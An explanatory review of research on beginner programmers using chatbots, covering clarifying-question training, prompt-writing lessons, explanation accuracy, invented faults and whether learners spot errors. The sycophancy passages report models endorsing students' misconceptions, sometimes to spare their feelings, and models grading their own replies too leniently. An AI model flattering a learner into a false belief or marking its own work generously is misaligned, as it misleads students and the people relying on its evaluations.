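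The researchers created their training data in three steps:

1. They took a collection of 10,000 programming problems and had Google's Gemini rewrite them to be ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, which gave 29,896 flawed versions.
2. Gemini compared each flawed version with the original and wrote questions that would recover what had been lost, without mentioning that an original existed.
3. They fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to respond to each flawed problem with the matching questions.

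The researchers tested the models on flawed versions of the problems in HumanEval, a common benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. If a model asked a question, it received an answer and then had to write the program. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each reply contained a question and whether the question was good. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand, and their rates differed from GPT-4o mini's by less than 12%.

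| Model | Asked a question | Asked a good question | Correct code, flawed problems | Correct code, original problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 24.1% | 21.3% | 42.0% | 73.6% |
| ClarifyCoder | 57.4% | 47.7% | 35.3% | 73.0% |
| ClarifyCoder, trained only on the wording of the questions | 63.6% | 51.9% | 29.4% | 74.9% |

Training made ClarifyCoder ask far more questions, and better ones. Giving untrained models a few examples in the prompt, or telling them to reason step by step, had less effect. ClarifyCoder did about as well on the original problems as before training, so it probably asked few needless questions when nothing was missing.

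ClarifyCoder's code for flawed problems was correct less often than that of DeepSeek Coder, the model it was built from, even though ClarifyCoder received answers to its questions. CodeQwen, which never asked anything, did best. Wu and colleagues suspect that it had seen the original problems in training and could have filled the gaps from memory. That would not explain why ClarifyCoder did worse than DeepSeek Coder, which is probably because every training example ended with a question, so ClarifyCoder was not trained to use the reply. On incomplete problems, which most resemble a beginner's request with a fact left out, ClarifyCoder asked a question 76% of the time and DeepSeek Coder 51%, but both wrote correct code 32% of the time.

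The test also assumed that the user answers every question correctly. A beginner can look up whether 50 counts as a pass, but a question about which kinds of input the function should accept may be as hard for them as the original problem.

### Teaching students to ask

Xiao and colleagues taught students to write "pedagogical prompts", which direct a chatbot to act as a tutor. Each prompt has six components: the role the AI should play, the learner's level, the problem, the specific difficulty, limits on the reply (such as not giving the solution), and a tutoring method (such as a worked example or a series of guiding questions).

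The researchers first surveyed 36 teachers of introductory courses, about 69% of whom wanted to spend one to two hours of class time on the skill. They then designed a lesson in which students helped fictional classmates who were stuck on a programming task. For most components, a student chose the best option from a list and then wrote that part of the prompt. GPT-4o checked each draft and suggested improvements, and after three failed attempts the student saw a sample answer. Students spent 30 to 40 minutes on three such scenarios.

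The 22 students, who had recently taken a first programming course, wrote prompts for three similar scenarios before the lesson and three after it. Graders gave each component a score from 0 to 1.

| Component | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Learner's level | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Limits on the reply | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Tutoring method | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Specific difficulty | 0.70 | 0.95 |
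| The problem | 0.77 | 0.94 |

All six averages rose, but the rise was smallest for the problem and the specific difficulty, the components that contain the facts a chatbot needs to answer correctly. Students already included most of these facts before the lesson, perhaps because the scenario listed the task, the code and the output. The lesson mainly taught them to tell the chatbot how to teach, which may well be useful but would not help a student who had forgotten to paste in `clean()`.

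The study also had no control group, and the graders looked for the same six components that the lesson had just taught. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the chatbot's replies before and after the lesson, or test whether the students learned more programming. Most students were very willing to keep using such prompts. Six had reservations, and three of them found the prompts too long. Another student thought it redundant to keep writing "act as a tutor" and "I'm a Python beginner".

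Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2025), in *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, studied eighteen students at a Dutch high school who used a chatbot built into their programming environment for two six-week periods. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and had instructions to guide students without giving solutions. The researchers sorted the students' messages into Nelson-Le Gall's categories of instrumental requests (for understanding) and executive requests (for a solution).

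In the first six weeks, students who made a larger share of executive requests had much lower midterm grades (a correlation of −0.85). This does not show that the requests caused the low grades, because weaker students may have needed more solutions. About a fifth of all messages were questions copied from the exercises.

The researchers then led a class discussion about the two kinds of request, and each student reviewed their own messages with a researcher in a short private session. Afterwards, the share of executive requests fell significantly among the 14 students whose messages could be compared. Before the lesson, students commonly hit an error, asked for a fix and pasted it in. After the lesson, more students asked a question once their code had run successfully, which suggests that they were planning the next step or trying to understand a concept.

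The average exam grade rose from 7.28 to 7.56 out of 10, which could be due to chance or an easier exam. One student, whom the researchers call Sam, made mostly executive requests at first (58%) and mostly instrumental ones later (64%), but Sam's grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. Valle Torre and colleagues conclude that better requests may not make up for gaps in basic knowledge.

They also attribute the change in requests to the lesson, which is more than their design can show. Their comparison group was 19 students at another school who had no lesson. In that group, the share of executive requests rose and fell without a clear trend, and the students gradually used the chatbot less. But the schools and teachers differed, and the researchers did not assign students to the groups. The lesson taught students what kind of help to ask for, so a student could follow it and still leave out the error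 message.

### Whether students should have to write the question

Students put more into words with a form or a lesson than with a plug-in, which lets them write very little. Teachers choosing between these approaches need to know whether students learn anything from writing the request.

Collecting the context automatically should improve answers. In the experiment with Java error messages, GPT-4 did far better when it had the code, and a plug-in includes the code every time. Writing a full request may also be too much effort for a struggling beginner. Xiao and colleagues teach prompting, but they argue that learners should not be solely responsible for it. They suggest ready-made templates and software that infers a student's level.

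However, students often have to understand a problem better before they can describe it. One student in that study liked the new prompts because writing one "forces me to first understand which step" is causing the trouble. Xiao and colleagues also cite a theory that students learn more deeply from activities in which they produce more, such as writing something new rather than choosing from a list. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* raises a similar worry, that students who get working solutions from minimal prompts may stop planning their work and checking their own progress.

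None of these studies tested the question directly. The closest evidence is a quiz that Nam and colleagues gave after each task. Participants understood the code about equally well whether they had used the plug-in or a web search, so there was no sign that the plug-in harmed understanding. But the sessions were short, and people typed more questions into the plug-in than they clicked buttons, so the study did not compare writing with not writing. Some participants also changed the program without reading it properly, and one was surprised "by how little I had to know about" the code. The researchers call this behaviour comprehension outsourcing, and it is offloading if the purpose of the exercise is to learn to read code.

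Xiao and colleagues plan a classroom experiment in which some students will choose the parts of a prompt and others will write them. The experiment would show which method teaches prompting better, but not necessarily which one teaches programming better.

Whether a tool should supply missing information or students should learn to supply it themselves probably depends on what is missing. Copying an error message from one window to another is unlikely to teach anyone much, so a tool might as well do it. Software usually can't collect the result the student expected, because it exists only in the student's head or in the assignment. To say that `count_passes` should return 2 for the scores 50, 80 and 30, a student has to apply the rule for passing by hand, which is a useful exercise in itself.

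Finding the other relevant code falls between these two cases. A student who traces `result()` to `clean()` is practising a skill that programmers need, and a tool that fetches the file automatically removes that practice. That loss matters if the exercise is about reading code, but much less if the student is trying to finish a game.

A reasonable compromise would be a tool that collects the code and error message automatically, then has the student write what they expected and what they have tried. To test whether the writing helps students learn, researchers could collect the code and error message automatically for two groups, have only one group write the expected result before each chatbot answer, and later test both groups on new problems without a chatbot.

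## How accurate the explanations are

A model can explain a program wrongly even when its context includes the whole program, the error message and the expected result. Researchers have been counting such mistakes since 2022. Their best-known figures range from 33% to 99% correct, partly because models have improved greatly and partly because the researchers scored different things.

### What raters score

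Suppose a beginner asks what this function returns, and what happens if two words are equally long.

```python
def longest(words):
    best = ""
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > len(best):
            best = w
    return best
```

For the words "fig", "pear" and "plum", it returns "pear". "Plum" also has four letters, but only a longer word can replace the one already stored. Here are four unsatisfactory replies:

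| Reply | Problem |
|---|---|
| "It returns the longest word. If there is a tie, it returns the last one." | Incorrect: it returns the first one |
| "It returns the longest word." | Incomplete: it leaves out ties |
| "A `for` loop repeats its body once for each item in the list." | Irrelevant: it is true but does not answer the question |
| "Strict inequality makes the linear scan favour the earliest maximal element." | Too hard: it is true, but a beginner is unlikely to understand it |

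A rater who looks only for false statements would pass every reply except the one about the last word. A high score for correctness therefore doesn't mean a beginner would find the explanation useful.

Diagnosing broken code is a different task from explaining working code. The model has to work out what the program should do, find every place where it does something else, and avoid reporting faults that do not exist. Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, give an example from an online course in Dart, a language whose loops look much like Java's. A student was trying to print a list backwards:

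```dart
for (var i = list.length; i >= 0; i--) {
  var value = list[i];
  print('$value');
}
```

A list of three items has positions 0, 1 and 2, so a loop that starts at position 3 fails immediately. GPT-3.5 correctly told the student to start at `list.length - 1`, but it also told the student to remove an extra closing brace that did not exist. A student who followed both pieces of advice would have fixed the real fault and introduced a syntax error.

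Hellas and colleagues recorded separately whether a chatbot's reply named at least one real fault, whether it named all of them, and whether it invented any. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, argue that a tutor need not name every fault, since students usually improve a program step by step, but that inventing one is especially bad for learning.

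### From Codex to GPT-4

The early accuracy figures are for OpenAI's Codex. *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations* (2023) reports that in 2022 Sarsa and colleagues tried several kinds of explanation, including high-level descriptions, but concentrated on step-by-step accounts. They judged 67.2% of the line-by-line explanations correct. Sarsa and several co-authors soon summarised the result as "generally correct and thorough", which is generous given that about one in three was wrong.

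*Using Large Language Models to Enhance Programming Error Messages* (Leinonen, Reeves and colleagues, 2022) tested Codex on nine Python error messages that earlier research had found especially hard to read. For each message, the team wrote three programs that triggered it and had Codex explain each program's error three times. Two researchers with teaching experience rated the 81 replies. On average, they found a correct explanation in 48% of the replies and a correct fix in 33%. Codex offered a fix in 70% of the replies, so fewer than half of its fixes were correct.

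Accuracy varied widely by error message. Codex explained "can't assign to function call" correctly 83% of the time but "unexpected EOF while parsing" only 11% of the time. Python gives the second message when a program ends before a statement is complete. For a test program that ended with the line `while True:` and had nothing inside the loop, Codex incorrectly suggested adding more spaces at the start of each line, in the same confident tone as its correct answers.

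The explanations were also correct more often when the output was less random, with about 67% correct at the least random setting and about 39% at the default. The overall 48% combines both settings, so it depends on how Leinonen and colleagues ran the model as well as on the model itself.

Hellas and colleagues used real programs by beginners. The programs came from 150 of the 831 help requests that students sent to teachers of the Dart course in 2022, ten from each of the 15 exercises with the most requests. A teacher of the course found 275 faults in the 150 programs. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the exercise, the student's code and a standard question. They left out the students' messages because students rarely wrote more than that they were stuck.

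| Programs with faults in | Number | Reply named a real fault | Reply named every fault | Reply invented a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (all programs) | 150 | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| Conditions such as `if` | 37 | 86% | 35% | 49% |
| Loops | 30 | 97% | 73% | 40% |
| Format of the output | 25 | 72% | 44% | 52% |
| Unwanted output | 24 | 75% | 54% | 63% |

The paper's abstract gives 90%, 57% and 40% for the three measures, but those figures come from a preliminary sample of 30 requests. On the same requests, Codex named every fault in only 13% of its replies. GPT-3.5 did about as well when the researchers prompted it in Finnish.

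An exercise that is easy for a student can be hard for a model. For an exercise that asked students to read two numbers and print the difference, GPT-3.5 named every fault in only one of its ten replies and invented a fault in nine. It generally handled faults of logic better than faults in the exact format of the output, which the course's automatic tests also checked. In at least 20 of the 150 replies, the explanation didn't match the code beside it. One reply told the student to move a `return` to the end of the function but didn't move it in its own code.

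One teacher decided what counted as a fault. All 150 programs were broken, so the study does not show how GPT-3.5 would have handled a working program.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* summarises a study by Koutcheme and colleagues that used 150 help requests from an introductory Dart course. A reply counted as fully successful only if it named every fault and invented none. GPT-4 succeeded 99% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 70%, but GPT-4 graded the replies itself. Human raters had found invented faults in 48% of GPT-3.5's earlier replies, apparently to the same requests, so at most 52% of those replies could have met the standard. Unless GPT-3.5 had improved in the meantime, GPT-4 graded its replies too leniently, and it may have graded its own just as leniently.

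Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez were more cautious about GPT-4 Turbo. They gave it programs that first-year students in Barcelona had written in exams, and it did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but still made false statements. For example, one exercise was to compress text by counting repeated letters, so that AAABB becomes A3B2, and GPT-4 Turbo reported nonexistent problems in a student's correct solution.

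### Beginner code and current models

The old error rates no longer apply to short Python programs of the kind found in a first course, at least for the models that most students use. In October 2026, Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tested 13 models on code tracing, which means working out what a program prints without running it. The 60 questions covered 30 known misconceptions about Python. One used a program much like this:

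```python
marks = []
if len(marks) > 0 and marks[0] == 100:
    print("full marks")
else:
    print("not yet")
```

It prints "not yet". Because the list is empty, Python doesn't look for its first item. Students who believe that `and` always checks both sides expect an error.

Yeltekin also gave the models the wrong answers and asked what the student had misunderstood. These are some of the results:

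| Model | Multiple-choice and true/false (60) | Open-ended (27) | Named the misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 100% | 92.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 95.0% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 83.3% | 63.0% | 55.0% |

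All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered every multiple-choice and true/false question correctly. A student who runs a small model on a laptop, or whose university runs one to protect students' data, may still get wrong answers about very short programs. The test is limited because Claude Fable 5 wrote the questions, with human review, and each question covers a single idea.

Even the strongest models were less reliable at identifying what the student had misunderstood. They did worse with multiple-choice answers (77% to 87%) than with true/false answers (93% to 97%), probably because a wrong choice among four options can have several causes. They did better when they could choose from a list of all 30 misconceptions (92% to 98%). The test did not let the models ask the student another question before deciding, as a teacher often would.

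Beginners write prompts less carefully than researchers do, but this seems to matter little for code typical of a first course. In *A Study on How Free Use of LLMs Assists Novices* (Sajib, Tamang and colleagues, 2026), students in an introductory course prompted a model however they liked, with no training. They mainly asked for an explanation of the whole program, one piece of its logic, or a concept. Their prompts varied a great deal, yet the explanations were "considerably accurate, and complete". *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), which looks at older models, finds that explanations generally cover most of the code but sometimes contain inaccuracies.

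Real questions from students are a harder test than textbook examples. For *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) collected 170 questions that students had asked in a first course and had experts write reference answers. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, could score higher than the typical answer from a teacher. Another model did the scoring, using a method that the researchers had checked, so the result depends on how well that model's scores reflect good teaching.

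Accuracy was much lower in a study of a less common language. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, tested nine models on a second-year course at McGill University. The course uses OCaml, a functional language, in which programmers build programs mainly by combining functions. The researchers asked each model 50 conceptual questions from exams and exam preparation, repeating each question five times. Topics included which definition a name refers to, how a program computes its result, and how to prove a statement about a program. GPT-4o answered 58.4% of the questions successfully, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 16.8%.

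The low scores could come from the language, the difficulty of the material or the age of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the scarcity of OCaml code in training data. They did not ask the models equivalent questions about Python, so they could not separate this from the other causes. Current models would probably score much higher, but a student who uses an unusual language still has more reason to check an explanation than one who uses Python.

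### Faults that do not exist

Current models still sometimes report faults in correct programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026) reported a test of six models on benchmark programs whose labels the researchers had checked. When asked only whether a program was correct, the models rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. When also asked to explain their verdict and supply a fix, they rejected 16.0%. They wrongly accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs under either prompt. Asking for a fix may suggest to the model that something needs fixing.

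Students usually ask for that combination. How much it matters depends on how many of their programs work. Suppose a student submits 100 programs and asks what is wrong with each one.

| Programs that already work | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs rejected | Share of rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 90 of 100 | about 14 | about 10 | 59% |

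The first row is close to the situation of a student who asks only after a program has failed. The second is close to that of a student who asks for a final check of programs that already pass their tests, and more than half of the rejections that student receives would be false.

This calculation probably overstates the problem, because many of the rejections counted as false were of programs that really were defective. Across 2,082 pairs of verdicts on correct programs, the false rejection rates were 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for a verdict with an explanation and fix. At 5.9%, about a third of the rejections in the second row would still be false. Jin and Chen had earlier found rates of 41.9% and 60.7%, using different models and unchecked labels. Mistakes in the benchmarks may have caused much of that apparent error. The test used benchmark programs, not beginners' code, so the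 rates for students could be higher or lower.

A student can check a fault the chatbot reports by asking it for an input that makes the program give the wrong result, then running the program on that input. If the result is right, the student has good reason to doubt that the fault exists. This works less well for complaints about style or efficiency, since the program may run correctly whether or not the complaint is valid.

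### When the student's own account is wrong

Beginners often include their own explanation in a question. A student might ask, "This returns the last of the longest words, right?" about code that does something else. An accurate reply has to correct the student.

Models can do this when their task is to check the explanation. Oli, Banjade and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?*, started from experts' explanations of introductory programs and altered them in three ways:

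- They deleted two neighbouring sentences to make an explanation incomplete.
- They put a typical beginner's mistake into the code, such as `>=` in place of `>`, and changed the explanation to match, so that it was wrong about the original program.
- They added typing errors or synonyms to explanations that were otherwise correct, to see whether the models would wrongly object to them.

The student in the question about `longest` makes the mistake with `>=`. The function would return "plum" with `>=`, so the student has accurately described a slightly different program.

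With simple prompts, GPT-4 found gaps and errors in code explanations better than Llama 3 and Mistral did. Models trained further on such examples found gaps better than models that were only prompted. Because Oli and colleagues created the explanations artificially, the mistakes were more clear-cut than real ones. A beginner's explanation may be vague throughout, with no sentence that a model could identify as missing or false.

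A beginner's ordinary question may contain a false statement that the model has no instruction to check. In the closest experiment to this situation, *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) inserted comments that contradicted what programs did. The comments didn't change the programs' output, which 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 had to predict. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% on short artificial programs and from 65% to 46% on human-written solutions to programming problems.

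Plausible but wrong hints about the result hurt some models more than misleading comments did. On the human-written programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points to misleading comments but 32 points to a wrong hint. Changing meaningful function and variable names to neutral ones lowered the models' average on those programs by about 8 points, which suggests that they were partly relying on names. If a beginner calls a function `average` when it returns the middle value, a model could wrongly assume from the name that it computes an average, as a hurried human reader might.

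Reasoning step by step made the models more robust but did not eliminate the problem. Three models built to reason at length, including OpenAI's o3-mini, resisted most of the changes but produced two to three times as many tokens. The strongest current models also reason before they answer, so a false comment in a short program would probably mislead them much less often.

Chatbots also sometimes give in when a student insists on a misconception. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In each conversation, the student stated a misconception, the model replied, and the student pushed back by citing notes or a teacher, asking not to be told they were wrong, or using advanced terms that did not fit the situation. Each model endorsed or blurred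 the misconception in about 14% of its final replies.

In computer science, one of six subjects in the test, the two models gave in to the student in 97 of about 756 replies (13%), and in 54 of those they did so to spare the student's feelings. On computer science questions, GPT-5.2 gave in to almost 20% of the emotional appeals but to fewer than 2% of the attempts to impress it with jargon. Over all six subjects, Claude gave in to jargon more often than to emotional appeals.

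The true rates may be higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude each judged all the replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci settled their disagreements by hand. GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies, but the final count included 322 sycophantic ones. This is another reason to be wary of GPT-4's 99% score when it marked its own work. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both models had judged not sycophantic, and found that 10 were. If that share held for all such replies, the overall rate would be above 20%. But the conversations were artificial and designed to apply pressure, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

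Most of these misconceptions were about general concepts. There seems to be no published test in which current models receive a piece of code together with a student's false description of it. Until there is one, a student could sensibly ask "What does this return for fig, pear and plum?" before offering a theory. A student who never states a theory gives the chatbot no chance to correct it, but could still compare the answer with what they had expected. Few students are likely to notice when a chatbot agrees too easily. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 71% of the 24 students saw no difference between a chatbot built to agree with their mistakes and one built to correct them.

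### Correct but too long or too hard

In *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations*, explanations of introductory Java and Python examples scored very high on correctness but lower on completeness and conciseness. Their reading level stayed fairly constant at about American grades 7 and 8 (roughly ages 12 to 14), although the explanations themselves varied with the prompt, the programming language and the version of the model.

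A beginner may not understand a text even if its reading level suits a 13-year-old, because the researchers' formula is based on the length of sentences and words. "A tuple is a fixed list" and "A thunk is a late call" both count as very easy, but a student who has never heard of a thunk will learn little from the second sentence.

In the study by Hellas and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did not adjust well to beginners, even though the prompt said the student was taking an introductory course. In 17 of the 150 replies, it suggested something the course did not teach. One student had to calculate the average length of several long jumps and had written only a message, a line that read a number, and the beginning of a loop. GPT-3.5 said the student was on the right track, then described the whole solution and supplied finished code that used an operator for handling missing values, which the course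 had not covered. The advice may all have been correct, but a student at that stage needed the next step. Hellas and colleagues thought that fewer than ten of the replies could be sent to students unedited, mostly because the others gave away the solution.

Length is a related problem. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which over 77% of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions were too wordy. In the lab study by Sarma and colleagues, ChatGPT's replies were long, while human tutors aimed their explanations at the student's particular difficulty. A chatbot that knows little about the student may cover several possibilities, and the beginner then has to find the relevant one. The student can ask for a shorter answer, but the model may leave out the detail that mattered, such as what happens in a tie.

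Clearer wording does not necessarily help people fix code. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave 103 people with some Python experience a faulty program to repair. Some saw Python's own error message, and others saw a version that Llama 3.1 8B had rewritten as either brief practical advice or a fuller explanation of the likely cause. People found the brief version clearer and less demanding than the original, but neither rewritten version led to significantly more repairs, faster repairs or fewer attempts. Each person worked on only one program, and about 35 people saw each version of the message, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

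The style of a reply may also affect whether a student keeps working on the problem. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, July 2026) analysed 16,851 replies that ChatGPT had sent to 203 students. A model sorted the replies by style and judged whether the student's next message showed progress, such as a meaningful follow-up question. The model agreed with human raters on 82% of a sample.

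| Style of reply | Next message showed progress | Next message showed the problem was unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the student's work | 82.4% | 1.4% |
| Explanation, then answer | 79.5% | 2.7% |
| Partial hint | 76.9% | 5.8% |
| Diagnosis of a fault | 74.8% | 11.6% |
| Direct answer with little explanation | 62.7% | 8.9% |

The differences are statistically significant but small overall. Abrar and colleagues did not assign the styles at random, and students who receive a diagnosis usually have a harder problem than students who want their work checked. Among students who seemed very confused, 10.3% repeated the same problem after a direct answer, compared with 5.3% after other replies. The students were in an advanced course on artificial intelligence, so beginners may react differently.

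The analysis also leaves out replies that students did not answer. A direct answer that solved the problem would often have ended the conversation, as would one that made the student give up, so the percentages would include neither. A wrong explanation that the student believed could also count as progress.

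## Whether beginners notice a wrong explanation

A wrong explanation does little harm if the student notices the mistake. In the most direct experiment so far, learners rarely reported a chatbot's mistakes, even though they had a textbook and a search engine. Those learners were studying statistics, but several other experiments show how people judge descriptions of code.

### Why mistakes are hard to notice

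Suppose a student pastes in this function and asks what it does:

```python
def add_bonus(scores):
    new = scores
    for i in range(len(new)):
        new[i] = new[i] + 5
    return new
```

The chatbot replies, "This copies your list, adds 5 to every score in the copy and returns the copy. Your original list stays the same." The function does add 5 to every score and return the result, but it makes no copy. In Python, `new = scores` gives the same list a second name, so the loop changes the student's original scores.

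A current model would be unlikely to get such a short function wrong. Many beginners, however, believe that `new = scores` makes a copy, so this explanation would agree with what they already think. To notice the mistake, the student has to know how Python handles lists, which the explanation should have taught. An experienced programmer would notice it quickly but wouldn't need the explanation.

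A student who can't tell whether an explanation is correct may judge it by its wording. This often works with people, because a teacher who explains something clearly usually understands it. It works badly with a chatbot, which can write a false explanation as smoothly as a true one.

False statements also tend to come mixed with true ones. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* describes a study in which teaching assistants judged explanations of faulty code. They found at least one correct statement in 93% of the model-written explanations and at least one incorrect statement in 50%. A student who finds that one sentence is true therefore can't assume that the next one is. In a 2024 study that Rahe and Maalej cite, even human evaluators missed some of the false information.

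### What each check can catch

Beginners can still check an explanation by running the code, tracing it by hand, or consulting another source. The table shows what would happen if the student tried each method on `add_bonus` with the scores 70 and 80.

| Check | What the student finds | Does it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the function and look at the result | 75 and 85, as expected | No |
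| Run the function, then print the original list | 75 and 85, although it should still be 70 and 80 | Yes |
| Trace the values by hand | Depends on what the student thinks `new = scores` does | Only if the student knows that it makes no copy |
| Look up how to copy a list | `new = scores` does not make a copy | Yes, if the student thinks of looking this up |
| Ask the chatbot whether it is sure | It may correct itself or repeat the mistake | Not reliably |

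Running the code is the strongest check because the result does not depend on the student's beliefs or the model's explanation. But the student has to know what to look for, and one way to find out is to turn each sentence of the explanation into a prediction that could fail. If "Your original list stays the same" is true, for example, printing `scores` afterwards will show 70 and 80. This does not work for sentences that imply nothing about the program's output, such as a claim that a loop is the usual way to do something.

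When students trace code by hand, they apply their own understanding of Python, including any misconceptions. A debugger avoids this problem by showing the values of variables after each line. A textbook or Python's documentation is good for checking general points, such as how to copy a list, but contains nothing about the student's own program. A second chatbot can look at the program, but may make the same mistake as the first.

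If a chatbot changes its answer when a beginner challenges it, the first answer may still have been right. Kasneci and Kasneci found that models sometimes change their answers to agree with students who are wrong.

Students can do well once they are told there is a fault. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in the second semester of 2025, in the same Auckland course as the earlier experiments on writing prompts. GPT-4o mini again wrote code from the students' descriptions. If the code worked, the software usually planted a small fault in it, such as counting each negative number twice. It then ran the code on hidden tests and showed the student any failure.

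When the first reply contained a planted fault and the student chose to edit the code, 92% of the edits led to a working program without another prompt. The typical edit changed only four characters. However, the course had warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes, and they knew from the failed test that this program contained one. The 92% therefore measures how well students repair faults, and is weak evidence of whether they would have noticed them.

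### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested whether learners notice a chatbot's mistakes, though in introductory statistics rather than programming. They built a chatbot into an online lesson and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson's topics. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they wished. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

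Learners had about a 15% chance, on average, of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% accuracy on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for learners whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also reduced learners' confidence in their own ability.

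Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the share who noticed could be somewhat higher than 15%. The study was also quasi-experimental, which usually means that the researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points. The gap is probably larger than a real chatbot would cause, because the researchers deliberately put each error in the topic the learner was about to practise.

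Learners often checked a reply only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. Li points out that this may not work for people who know little about the subject or have it wrong. The student who thinks that `new = scores` makes a copy would see no conflict in an explanation that made the same mistake. Other learners, especially those new to a topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better and accepted its answers without checking.

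People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, while non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported them less often. When the chatbot made errors, accuracy on the practice problems fell most among women and among people who knew less about statistics beforehand. Li suggests that teachers might wait until students have learned the basics of a concept before introducing chatbots.

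Programming students can run the code to check an explanation, which the statistics learners could not do. But the statistics learners had other good ways of checking and mostly did not catch the errors. No one seems to have published an experiment that plants errors in a chatbot's explanations of code and counts how many beginners notice them.

One experiment in mathematics had a more encouraging result. For *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve problems. The feedback contained errors every time for one group, half of the time for another and never for a third, while a fourth group received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who received none. They also spent more time on the problems and were more confused, and the researchers think they noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Learners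 with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

But feedback that is always wrong is not much like a real chatbot's, and it gives learners many chances to become suspicious. Feedback that is wrong half of the time is a closer match, and Steinbach and colleagues do not report a significant improvement for the group that received it. The tests before and after the feedback also used identical questions, so the study does not show whether learners could have solved new ones.

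### Reading what the code should do

Beginners often see in code what its description leads them to expect. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, studied 32 students at Northeastern University who had completed one introductory course and no later one. In each of five tasks, a student read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. The student then saw code that Code Llama, an open model from Meta, had written for the same problem, and predicted what that code would return for the same inputs. Half of the generated functions were faulty.

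One function was supposed to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list. Given "tab" and "cat", it should return "bat" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting them, so it would return "tab" and "cat".

Students predicted all three outputs correctly from the description in 95 of the 160 tasks (59%), but from the code in only 52 (32.5%). They did significantly worse when the code was faulty. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same output for the code as for the description at least once when the code returned something else. The researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs and that finding these was the point of the study. Only three students later said they had made a mistake because they assumed that the code worked.

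Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to trust the output of an automated system. The students may also have relied on the description when they could not follow the code. Their situation resembles reading a wrong explanation, because a clear description appears beside code that does something else. But these students knew the description stated what the code was supposed to do. Someone reading a chatbot's explanation thinks it states what the code actually does, and so has even less reason to look for a mismatch.

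Tracing was the most common way of checking, and 19 students named it as their main method. Only three mentioned making up their own examples. Tracing often failed because the code contained something unfamiliar. Eighteen students met Python features they did not know, such as `[::-1]`, which reverses a piece of text, and 13 did not know some library functions.

Unfamiliar code could also make a student too suspicious. One student saw a function that called itself, a normal technique known as recursion. The student would not have written it that way, concluded that it was wrong and predicted that every input would cause an error.

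Experience does not seem to solve the problem. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true and stops the program if it is false. The participants read short functions and judged whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written a correct assertion about each function's result.

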